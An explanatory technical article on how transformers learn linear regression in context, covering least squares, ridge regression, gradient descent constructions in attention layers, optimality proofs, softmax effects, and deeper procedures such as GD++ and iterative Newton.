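# How Transformers Learn Linear Functions from Examples in the Prompt

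## The task and the parts of a transformer that matter for it

In-context learning means inferring a task from examples in the prompt and applying it to a new input without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, given the prompt "1→5, 2→8, 3→11, 4→", a model should continue with 14, because all three pairs follow the rule "multiply by 3, then add 2". The last input, here 4, is called the query. While the model processes the prompt, only its activations change. These are the temporary values that the network computes for each input.

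Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and they show in-context learning on many kinds of task. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of French words paired with their English translations to explain why these successes are hard to interpret. The model may have learned a new task from the examples, or the examples may only have identified one of the many tasks already in its training text. Functions on numbers make it easier to tell, since an experimenter can draw a new function for every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out a further advantage of linear regression. Statisticians already know the best answers, so researchers can ask which known procedure a trained transformer matches.

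### Linear and affine functions

A linear function has the form y = w·x. If x is a single number, w is the slope of a line through the origin. If x is a list of d numbers, so is w, and w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. An affine function adds a constant, the intercept, so it has the form y = w·x + b. The rule in the opening example is affine, with w = 3 and b = 2. The distinction affects the prediction, even though everyday usage calls any straight line linear. The line through the origin with the smallest squared error on the three pairs has slope 54/14, or about 3.86, and gives roughly 15.4 for the query instead of 14.

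Adding an entry that always equals 1 to every input turns an affine problem into a linear one. The extended input is (x, 1), the extended weights are (w, b), and their dot product is w·x + b. For the query above, (3, 2)·(4, 1) = 12 + 2 = 14. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method to fold a network's constant terms into its weights. A prompt that contains only pairs of numbers does not include this extra entry, so a network must produce the constant internally or handle the intercept in some other way.

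### Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent

Suppose the prompt holds n examples, with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ. Least squares picks the w that minimises the summed squared error, Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². With the inputs stacked as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs as a vector y, the solution is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

whenever the inverse exists. On the opening example, with the constant 1 appended, it gives exactly (3, 2). The inverse does not exist when there are fewer examples than entries in x. Infinitely many choices of w then fit the examples perfectly, and the usual convention is to take the shortest one, the "minimum-norm" solution.

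Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ|w|², where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and its solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 1, the opening example gives (3, 1.5) and an answer of 13.5. That looks like a worse answer, and for exact data from a known affine rule it is. The penalty pays off when the outputs contain noise.

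The reason comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose that every entry of w comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and that each output carries Gaussian noise with variance σ². The probability of a given w after seeing the examples is then proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed outputs under it. The negative logarithm of that product is, apart from constants,

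Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2σ² + |w|² / 2τ²

Multiplying through by 2σ² gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ², so ridge regression finds the most probable w. The distribution over w is also Gaussian, so its most probable value is its mean, and predicting with the mean gives the lowest expected squared error. Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal in this sense, and *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses it as a benchmark for trained transformers. More noise means a larger λ. As the noise goes to zero, so does λ, and the ridge solution approaches least squares.

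Gradient descent reaches the answer gradually. It starts from some w, measures the error on each example, and moves w against the slope of the squared error. If the loss is the squared error averaged over the examples and halved, one step is

w′ = w − (η/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the step size. From w = 0 this reduces to (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, a sum of the inputs in which each counts in proportion to its output. One step with η = 0.1 takes the opening example from (0, 0) to (1.8, 0.8), which gives 8 for the query. Further steps close the gap to 14, provided η is small enough. The attraction for a network is that no step involves a matrix inverse. As *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) notes, an inverse requires division, which gradient descent replaces with repeated multiplication and addition, and attention can carry out a step of this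 kind.

### Residual stream, attention heads and MLP layers

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words, pieces of words or digits. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. Elhage and colleagues explain that the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

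Each layer consists of several attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads move information between positions, and each has two separable parts:

- The query-key part sets where information comes from. It computes a query vector at the receiving position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one, and the product of the two gives a score for each position. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1.
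- The output-value part sets what moves. It multiplies the residual stream at each source position by a fixed matrix, and the head adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the output of a head at position i as Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼW. Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, xⱼ is the residual stream at j (not an input number as it was above), and W is the output-value matrix. In the opening prompt, a head at the last position, where the model must answer, could put most of its weight on the positions of 5, 8 and 11 and bring in a transformed copy of their contents.

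The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. Because the MLP cannot read from other positions, comparing examples requires attention at some point, though the MLP may do much of the arithmetic once attention has moved the needed values to one position.

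Depth, the number of layers, matters because heads within a layer run in parallel, while later layers can use the output of earlier ones. A procedure with several successive steps therefore needs depth. In the constructions of Akyürek and colleagues, n steps of an algorithm take n times as many layers as one step. After the last layer, a language model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token. This conversion is linear, so Ferrando and colleagues can split each score into contributions from every head and MLP layer. Researchers use such splits to look for the components that produce an answer.

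### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity, such as the slope w, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on prompts outside its training set, the activations contain the quantity, though the network may not use it.

*PatchLens* (2026) describes activation patching as three runs: one on a source prompt, one on a target prompt that differs from it in some chosen respect, and one on the target prompt with an activation from the source run replacing the original. If the answer shifts towards that of the source prompt, the activation carries information about the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the test does not detect anything the prompts have in common.

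Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts, which removes the output's information about the current prompt. If accuracy drops, the model needs that component for the task. The drop can understate the component's importance, because Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that partly compensate when another head fails.

### Two research settings

Some researchers train a transformer from scratch only on prompts of input-output pairs from a family of functions. Such a regression-trained transformer is usually small, and its training data contains no text. Other researchers take a language model such as Llama or Gemma, which was pretrained to predict text, and prompt it with numbers.

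Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave pretrained Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters between 0 and 49 input-output pairs as text, with inputs of one to four dimensions. They also ran comparisons on Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The functions were random curves and surfaces of varying smoothness, so the task was broader than fitting a line. With more examples, the models' errors generally approached those of a statistical method built with knowledge of how the functions were generated. They were also well below the error expected from copying the output of the nearest example. Language models can therefore do real regression on numbers in text, but we can't tell from error curves how they do it.

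*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) gives several reasons not to assume that language models share the mechanism that researchers can study in detail in regression-trained transformers. A regression-trained transformer is trained on the same kind of task that researchers later test it on, and every prompt has the same layout of pairs followed by a query. Ordinary text does not consistently supply such tasks, and in language models in-context learning emerges as a by-product of predicting the next word. One well-known construction for gradient descent, if scaled to a Llama model, would need more than 99.99% of the entries in certain attention matrices to be zero, but Shen and colleagues found the actual matrices far less sparse. They also argue more generally that proving some weights make a transformer run an algorithm does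 not establish that training on text produces such weights.

Regression-trained transformers and language models also differ in the form of the numbers they handle. A regression-trained transformer usually receives each input as a vector of real numbers and returns a real number. A language model receives digits as tokens and must choose the tokens of its answer, so it has to convert between written numbers and quantities or find a way to avoid converting. A mechanism found in one setting is therefore only a hypothesis about the other until it is tested there.

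### The experiment of Garg and colleagues

Later work on transformers trained for regression has followed the setup of Garg and colleagues. For each training prompt, they drew a weight vector w and a series of inputs from standard Gaussian distributions in 20 dimensions, then computed the outputs y = w·x without noise or an intercept. The prompt was the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. They padded each output with zeros to the length of an input, and used a learned linear map to turn each input and padded output into an embedding.

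The model used the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 9.5 million parameters. At each xᵢ, it predicted yᵢ from xᵢ and the pairs before it. Training minimized the squared error of these predictions, averaged over all positions, so it covered every number of examples from 0 to 40. It ran for 500,000 steps, each with 64 new prompts. To speed up training, Garg and colleagues started with 5-dimensional inputs and short prompts, then gradually increased the input dimension and prompt length.

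They then tested the model on new functions and divided the squared error by 20, so that always answering 0 would score about 1. Least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples, which are enough to determine w completely. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. It also matched least squares with fewer than 20 examples, too few for any method to recover all of w. There the model behaved as if it used only the part of w that the examples determine, which is the minimum-norm solution. The model matched least squares less well on unfamiliar inputs. Its error at 40 examples rose to 0.58 when the test inputs were three times their usual size.

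Memorising weight vectors from training cannot explain these results. The model was trained on about 32 million of them, and Garg and colleagues calculated that choosing the best one for each test prompt would still leave an error of around 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors did nearly as well as the original, although choosing the best of those would leave an error of about 0.5.

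The simplest learning rule among the baselines had far higher error than the transformer. It estimated w by averaging yᵢxᵢ over the examples, which is the same as one gradient descent step from w = 0 with η = 1. Small transformers can also learn from examples in the prompt. *Understanding in-context learning in transformers* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) reports the same basic ability, on a simpler version of the task, in networks of one to five layers with 17,000 to 84,000 parameters. The error fell as layers and examples increased.

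Garg and colleagues compared predictions, which often aren't enough to identify an algorithm. Given 40 noise-free examples in 20 dimensions, least squares, ridge regression with a tiny penalty, and a long run of gradient descent all give almost the same prediction. Garg and colleagues did not establish which procedure their network had learned, or how far language models do anything similar.

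## How one attention layer can take one step of gradient descent

Garg and colleagues could not tell from predictions alone which procedure their network had learned. Another approach is to work out by hand which weights would carry out a known procedure, then look for those weights in a trained model. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) did this for gradient descent. They found weights that make a single attention head reproduce one gradient descent step exactly, if the head has no softmax. Such a head uses linear attention, which multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results. These scores can be negative or larger than 1.

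### Changing the data instead of the weights

Gradient descent changes w, but an attention layer can't do this directly because its matrices stay fixed while it processes a prompt. The layer can only add something to the vector at each token, so we have to rewrite the gradient step as a change to the data.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and w is the current slope. One step adds

Δw = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

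to it. (Here η absorbs the factor 1/n from the earlier formula, so the step is a plain sum over the examples.) After the step, the error on example i is

(w + Δw) xᵢ − yᵢ = w xᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw xᵢ)

The right-hand side is the error that the old w would make if the output were yᵢ − Δw xᵢ instead of yᵢ. Subtracting Δw xᵢ from every output therefore changes the errors in the same way as adding Δw to w. An attention layer can subtract a value from an entry of a token.

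For a query x_q, the step changes the prediction by

Δw x_q = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)(xᵢ x_q)

In each term, yᵢ − w xᵢ depends only on the example, while xᵢ x_q depends on both the example and the query. Linear attention computes a sum of the same form, multiplying each example's value by a score. The score is the product of the example's key and the query vector at the last position.

### The matrices and a worked example

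A head can only use yᵢ and xᵢ together in this way if both are in the same token. von Oswald and colleagues therefore made each example one vector (xᵢ, yᵢ), and entered the query as (x_q, 0), with an empty slot for the answer. If gradient descent starts from w = 0, the matrices are simple:

- The query and key matrices keep the input and erase the output, turning (x, y) into (x, 0). The score between example i and the query is then xᵢ x_q.
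- The value matrix erases the input and flips the sign of the output, turning (x, y) into (0, −y).
- The projection matrix, which the head applies to the sum of its values, multiplies everything by η.

For inputs with d entries, an identity matrix replaces the single 1 that selects x, and the score becomes the dot product xᵢ·x_q.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow y = 2x, and the query 3. The head at the query's position computes:

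| Token | Score | Value in the output slot | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | −24 |
| (3, 0) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to −30. With η = 0.2, the head adds −6 to the query's empty slot, and a final multiplication by −1 gives the correct answer, 6. With η = 0.1, the answer is 3. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same results. One step from w = 0 adds η times Σ yᵢxᵢ = 2 + 8 = 10 to the weight, so η = 0.2 gives w′ = 2 and a prediction of 6, while η = 0.1 gives w′ = 1 and a prediction of 3.

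The layer computes the change in the prediction directly from the examples, without storing the slope w′ = 2. A probe for the slope in this layer could therefore fail even though the layer does gradient descent.

The layer also changes the example tokens, which become (1, 1) and (2, 2) when η = 0.1. The second entry of each is the original output minus the prediction after the first step. Another layer could use these differences to take a second step.

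If gradient descent starts from some other slope w₀, the value matrix must turn (x, y) into (0, w₀x − y), and the query's slot must begin at −w₀x_q instead of 0.

### Why one step size cannot suit every prompt

The step size of 0.2 was right only because of the inputs in that prompt. If the examples follow y = w*x exactly, one step from zero gives

w′ = η (Σᵢ xᵢ²) w*

which equals w* only when η = 1/Σᵢ xᵢ². The inputs 1 and 2 have squares adding up to 5, so η should be 0.2. Now keep the rule y = 2x but use the inputs 1 and 3. The squares add up to 10, the step overshoots to w′ = 4, and the answer for the query 3 is 12 instead of 6. This prompt needed η = 0.1. Simply listing the two original examples twice has the same effect, since it doubles the sum. Dividing by the number of examples corrects for repetition, but inputs that are larger or smaller than usual remain a problem.

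With several input dimensions, choosing a new η for each prompt would not be enough either. One step gives w′ = ηXᵀXw*, which recovers every possible w* only if XᵀX is a multiple of the identity matrix. Least squares avoids this problem by multiplying by (XᵀX)⁻¹, which is different for every prompt. The layer's η is part of its weights and stays the same across prompts, so training can only find a value that works tolerably well on average.

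### How trained layers compare with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces these weights. They trained a single linear attention head on prompts of ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. They drew the input entries uniformly between −1 and 1 and the weight vectors from a standard Gaussian, added no noise, and scored only the answer to the query. They then compared the trained head with the hand-built layer, using the η that gave the lowest average error over 10,000 tasks.

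On 10,000 new tasks, the trained and hand-built layers had the same loss and made nearly identical predictions. Each layer's prediction is linear in the query, so its derivatives with respect to the query's entries form the weight vector that the layer has in effect computed from the examples. The cosine similarity between the two layers' weight vectors was almost exactly 1, meaning that they pointed in nearly the same direction.

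Different computations can produce similar outputs, so the team also compared the weights. Multiplying the key-query product by a constant and dividing the output-value product by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. After the team corrected for this rescaling, the trained matrices looked the same as the hand-built ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. The trained and hand-built layers also matched on larger inputs, where both did badly because the step size was too big. The evidence for this one-layer model therefore goes well beyond the matching error curves of Garg and colleagues, because it concerns the mechanism itself.

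### Proofs that one step is the best this layer can do

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, explained why training leads to one step of gradient descent. They assumed a single linear attention head, tokens that each hold an input-output pair, inputs and weight vectors drawn from standard Gaussians, and Gaussian noise with variance σ² on the outputs. Under these conditions, every setting of the attention weights that minimises the expected squared error predicts η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ·x_q for the query x_q, which is the prediction after one gradient descent step from zero with step size η.

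The proof begins by rewriting the loss. Apart from a constant, it equals the expected squared distance between the weight vector that the layer in effect uses and ŵ, the ridge regression solution with λ = σ². So the training loss rewards the layer for getting as close as it can to ridge regression. It cannot get all the way, because ridge regression needs the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I, and a single linear head can only compute low-degree polynomials of the inputs. The closest it can come is a multiple of Xᵀy, and the best multiple is

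η = E[ŵ·Xᵀy] / E[|Xᵀy|²]

where E stands for the average over prompts. Mahankali and colleagues credit Ahn and colleagues with a very similar result, obtained independently.

Training may not find the best weights, even when a proof identifies them. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that, for noise-free data, gradient flow converges to a global minimum. Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and unlimited prompts. Their proof requires small starting weights that already have zeros where the construction has them. The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues are useful here because they did not build in that pattern beforehand.

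The proof of Zhang and colleagues also covers inputs whose entries are correlated or differ in scale. If Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, N the number of examples in training prompts and M the number in the test prompt, the trained layer predicts

x_q · Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N) I

where tr Λ is the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ. This is preconditioned gradient descent, meaning that a fixed matrix, here Γ⁻¹, rescales the step differently in different directions. It can undo the typical shape of the training inputs, but it can't adapt to the inputs of one prompt.

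For standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and M = N, the formula reduces to an ordinary step with η = 1/(N + d + 1). In Garg and colleagues' setting of 20 dimensions and 40 examples, the step size is 1/61 and the expected error is 21/61, or about 0.34, on their scale where always answering 0 scores 1. Their 12-layer transformer reached an error of 0.0006, so it must do much more than take one such step. Extra examples at test time would not close the gap, because a layer trained on 40-example prompts learns to shrink its answers by about a third. Even with unlimited examples, its error would be about 0.12.

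Mahankali and colleagues proved that, under mild symmetry conditions, the best linear attention head still takes a gradient step for linear regression when the training outputs come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network. Letey, Lu and colleagues extended the analysis in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026), finding that linear attention learns only the linear part of the target function and that the rest acts like noise. The layer therefore learns gradient descent for linear regression mainly because its architecture allows little else. A richer network could implement other algorithms, and a proof about this layer does not establish which one it will learn.

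### What the softmax changes

With a softmax, the attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so the head can only return a weighted average of its values. In the worked example, scores of 3 and 6 become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and averaging the outputs 2 and 4 with these weights gives 3.9. Sharper or flatter attention would change the answer, but it would stay between 2 and 4 and could never reach 6. Multiplying the average by a constant would help on this prompt but make the answer worse on others.

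In the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax head failed to match gradient descent, but adding a second head closed most of the gap. They explain this using the approximation that eˢ is close to 1 + s when the score s is small. If one head uses the score s and another uses −s, subtracting the second from the first removes the 1 and leaves a term proportional to s, as in linear attention. They found much of this cancellation in the trained weights, although the two-head layer still did slightly worse than gradient descent.

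He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, studied this arrangement in more detail. They trained one-layer softmax models with various numbers of heads, starting from random weights. The heads split into a positive and a negative group with key-query weights of nearly equal size, and the output-value weights of all the heads summed to roughly zero. Because the softmax divides by the sum of all the weights, the difference between the groups is approximately proportional to

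Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x_q

where x̄ is the average input. He and colleagues call this a debiased gradient descent step. It differs from the plain step in subtracting the average input first, which may be part of the reason why the earlier two-head layer did not match plain gradient descent perfectly. A model with only one head learned kernel regression instead, a weighted average of the outputs in which examples similar to the query count for more, and had a higher error.

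Softmax attention also has an advantage over linear attention because it normalises automatically. Listing every example twice leaves its answer unchanged, but would double the answer of the unnormalised linear layer in the worked example. Consistent with this, He et al. found that softmax models worked on prompts longer than those in training, while linear attention needed an explicit correction for length.

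With very long prompts, even a single softmax head can behave linearly. Boursier and Boyer (2025) show this in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* using a property of Gaussian distributions. Weighting a Gaussian cloud of points by the exponential of a linear score shifts the cloud's average by an amount that is linear in the query. The cap in the worked example disappears because an unlimited Gaussian sample always contains more extreme points. Boursier and Boyer also bound the difference between a finite prompt and the infinite-prompt limit, and show that it stays small throughout training. The convergence result of Zhang and colleagues for linear attention therefore carries over to softmax attention when the inputs are Gaussian and the prompt is long enough. This is consistent with the weaker performance of single heads in the experiments of He and colleagues, which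 used prompts of limited length.

Other proofs concern what softmax attention can represent. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that several softmax heads can approximate gradient descent on a broad class of convex losses, including squared error. For classification, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, built softmax layers that each take an exact step of normalised gradient descent, which fixes the length of the step and uses the gradient only for its direction. They also proved that training a single layer can produce such weights, but the layer was trained to match the result of a gradient descent step, which makes it less surprising that it learned to perform one.

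Most theory about how softmax models train covers only one-layer models. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) lists only two earlier studies of multi-layer models, and both trained the layers one at a time.

### Causal masks and dependent data

Language models use a causal mask, which lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. In a one-layer model, the mask doesn't affect the final answer, because the query comes last and can read every example, but it does change the example tokens. In the worked example with η = 0.2 and no mask, both outputs drop to 0 after the step. With a mask, the first token can read only itself, so its output falls from 2 to 1.6. Later layers would then work with outputs left over from different gradient steps.

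A mask also lets a model predict at every position, which is how Garg and colleagues trained theirs. This makes a fixed step size even less suitable, because the best step size shrinks as examples accumulate. For noise-free, one-dimensional Gaussian inputs, the formula above gives a best η of 1/3 after one example and 1/42 after forty.

In text, each item depends on those before it, whereas the proofs so far assume independent examples. Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, dropped this assumption. Each prompt was a series of noisy measurements of a hidden state that evolves by a fixed linear rule specific to that prompt, and the model had to predict the next measurement. Each token paired a measurement with the one after it. The best single linear attention layer then takes one gradient descent step on the error of predicting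 each measurement from the one before it. The proof requires Gaussian noise, a rule under which the state does not grow without bound, and a distribution of rules that is symmetric around zero.

Vladarean and colleagues had no such proof for models that could use two or more previous measurements. They did connect a pattern in the trained weights to a generalisation of the conjugate gradient method, a faster relative of gradient descent. They also review earlier work on masked models trained to predict at every position. That work includes a construction that takes a separate gradient step at each position in parallel, and a proof that this is optimal for certain noise-free sequences.

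### Tasks that share an average

The optimality proofs above assume that the weight vectors average to zero, which makes w = 0 a sensible starting point. In real tasks, the average is often not zero. If most slopes in training are near 1.5, w = 1.5 is a better starting point. In the worked example, one step with η = 0.1 from w = 1.5 gives w′ = 1.75 and an answer of 5.25, while the same step from zero gives an answer of 3.

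Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (*In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, 2024) proved that a linear attention layer alone cannot make full use of such a shared average. Starting from w₀ requires a first guess of w₀·x_q in the query's output slot, but that slot begins empty. The extra error grows with the square of the average weight vector's length and shrinks no faster than one over the number of examples. Adding an MLP layer, also simplified to be linear, removes the problem because the MLP can multiply the input part of the query's token by learned starting weights and add the result to the output slot. The best such block takes one preconditioned gradient step from those learned weights.

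They then trained six-layer GPT-2 models with softmax attention on noise-free prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions. When the linear functions' weights averaged zero across tasks, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without. When every weight averaged 10, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without. The experiment supports the prediction that MLPs matter when the average is nonzero, but it does not show that the six-layer models took the gradient step described in the theory.

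### The objection that none of this is a language model

The results so far do not settle whether gradient descent explains in-context learning in language models. The clearest evidence concerns linear attention, which standard language models do not use. It also depends on tokens that already hold an input and its output side by side, whereas a language model reads them one after the other, as digits. The models in these experiments were also trained only on regression problems. In ordinary language, the examples may only identify a task that the model can already perform, and the construction does not explain how a model would turn such a prompt into a problem that gradient descent could solve.

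The sceptic can add that the match between trained and hand-built layers is less striking than it appears, because one gradient step from zero and a linear attention layer both give predictions that are linear in the query. The match got worse when von Oswald and colleagues used models closer to a standard transformer. If two linear predictors have a cosine similarity below 1, they compute different functions.

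Von Oswald and colleagues had already conceded much of this objection. They expected their findings to "only explain a limited part of a complex process", and described them as restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems. But they also hypothesised more generally that transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence learn from context by gradient-based optimisation, and suggested that language models use similar mechanisms. The objection doesn't undermine their one-layer results, but it does count against treating those results as evidence for the general hypothesis.

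Their own experiments partly address the complaint about tokens. They gave a two-layer model the inputs and outputs as separate tokens, so the model had to combine each pair itself. After about ten times as much training, it matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer's output became sensitive only to the neighbouring token. This is consistent with the first layer copying each output into its input's token and the second layer taking the gradient step. Training failed without a softmax in the first layer. The softmax therefore seems to help prepare the tokens for the gradient step, even though it interferes with the step itself.

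The results of He and colleagues and of Boursier and Boyer have considerably weakened the objection as it applies to softmax. Standard attention can closely approximate a gradient step, and ordinary training can produce that approximation, at least in one layer and on Gaussian regression data.

The complaint about training data still stands, because every model in these experiments and proofs learned from purpose-built numerical problems. Shen and colleagues found that Llama's attention matrices are far less sparse than the construction requires, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because sparsity depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its information. A language model that stored x and y along mixed directions of the residual stream could carry out the same step with matrices that have hardly any zeros.

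## What deeper networks compute

A single gradient step is far less accurate than Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer. More layers could close this gap, because each can start from the previous layer's output. Researchers have proposed several procedures that the layers might carry out. All of them eventually approach the least-squares answer, so they differ mainly in how quickly the error falls with depth.

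### Repeating the gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that K layers of linear attention carry out K gradient steps. In the worked example with (1, 2), (2, 4) and the query 3, a first layer with η = 0.1 gives the answer 3 and changes the examples to (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second identical layer computes 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, multiplies this by η and by the query to get 1.5, and adds it to the answer, which becomes 4.5. A third layer raises the answer to 5.25. The distance from the correct answer, 6, halves with every layer because each step multiplies the remaining error in the slope by 1 − η Σ xᵢ² = 0.5.

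With several input dimensions, the speed depends on the matrix S = XᵀX. If the examples follow y = w*·x exactly, one step gives

w* − w′ = (I − ηS)(w* − w)

Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of S by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and the eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the inputs vary in that direction. The step size must be small enough for the largest eigenvalue, so the error shrinks slowly in directions with small eigenvalues. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. With the best fixed η, each step multiplies the error in the slowest direction by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). For κ = 100, reducing this error a thousandfold takes about 345 steps, and 79% of it remains after 12. In general, the number of steps needed to reach an error ε grows like κ log(1/ε).

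### Rescaling the directions

A preconditioner speeds this up by taking larger steps in the directions where the inputs vary little. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that L layers of linear attention, with zeros in suitable places, compute exactly L steps of the form

w′ = w − A ∇R(w)

Here ∇R is the gradient of half the mean squared error over the examples, and A is a matrix in the layer's query-key weights, which can differ between layers. Setting A = ηI gives plain gradient descent. A does not change with the prompt, so it cannot equal the inverse of XᵀX/n for every prompt. The natural substitute is Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the training inputs.

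Ahn and colleagues showed that the slope of the training loss can be made as close to zero as desired with every A a multiple of Σ⁻¹. This does not prove that such weights minimize the loss, because the loss can have several flat points. They therefore also trained a three-layer model on prompts of 20 examples in five dimensions, where the variance in one direction was a sixteenth of the largest. The loss fell almost to zero, and all three matrices approached multiples of Σ⁻¹ rather than the identity. Because they imposed the pattern of zeros in advance, the experiment shows which preconditioner training produces, but not that unrestricted training leads to preconditioned gradient descent.

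### GD++, which also changes the inputs

In the constructions so far, a layer changes only the outputs stored in the tokens. If the value matrix keeps a multiple of the input as well, the layer can also change every input, including the query:

x ← (I − γS) x

where S is computed from the current inputs and γ is another learned number. Von Oswald and colleagues found this combination in trained models and named it GD++. The task remains linear after the change because the examples and the query all go through the same matrix.

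The change makes the inputs vary more evenly across directions. An eigenvalue λ of S becomes λ(1 − γλ)², so large eigenvalues shrink by a larger factor than small ones. Suppose S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, so κ = 4, and each layer's γ is one third of the inverse of the current largest eigenvalue. After successive layers, κ is about 2.1, 1.3, 1.05 and 1.002. Once the eigenvalues are close together, each layer roughly squares the remaining relative difference. The gradient steps in later layers then work almost equally well in every direction, so the error falls faster and faster with depth, whereas plain gradient descent reduces it by a constant factor per step.

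Ahn and colleagues also proved a result about flat points for this larger family of weights, and again trained a three-layer model. The matrices that change the inputs approached multiples of the identity, as GD++ requires when the training inputs vary equally in all directions. The gradient steps were small in the first layer and largest in the last, where the inputs varied more equally across directions.

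GD++ does not describe everything that linear attention learns. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) reports experiments on prompts of 20 examples in 10 dimensions, with the amount of noise varying from prompt to prompt. GD++ did poorly because it could not handle the full range of noise levels. The trained linear transformers had a clear advantage over the baselines when the range was wide, and usually needed fewer than 10 layers.

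### Newton's method for the inverse

Another approach is to estimate the inverse of S directly. Iterative Newton starts with a rough estimate M and repeats

M′ = 2M − MSM

The prediction at each stage uses w = MXᵀy. The reason this works is that I − SM′ = (I − SM)², so each iteration squares the remaining relative error. In the worked example, S = 5 and Xᵀy = 10. If M starts at 0.1, the first prediction is the same as after one gradient step with η = 0.1:

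| Further iterations | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 4 | 5.8125 | 5.9999 |

If M starts at ηI, k Newton iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps. For κ = 100, 9 Newton iterations replace the 345 gradient steps above. The number of iterations grows like log κ + log log(1/ε), a rate known as second-order convergence. The equivalence also means that the two methods can pass through the same predictions, so distinguishing them requires measuring how much progress each layer makes rather than looking at a single prediction.

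Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Their construction avoids storing the whole matrix M in one place. Each example's token holds its input xₜ and the product Mxₜ. An attention layer scores example j by xⱼ·Mxₜ and uses Mxⱼ as the value, which gives

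Σⱼ Mxⱼ (xⱼ·Mxₜ) = MSMxₜ

The layer subtracts half of this from Mxₜ, and the MLP doubles the result, giving M′xₜ. Three layers at the start prepare the first estimate, and five at the end produce the prediction. The width of the residual stream only has to grow in proportion to d, the number of input dimensions. The proof uses attention that has no causal mask and replaces the softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero.

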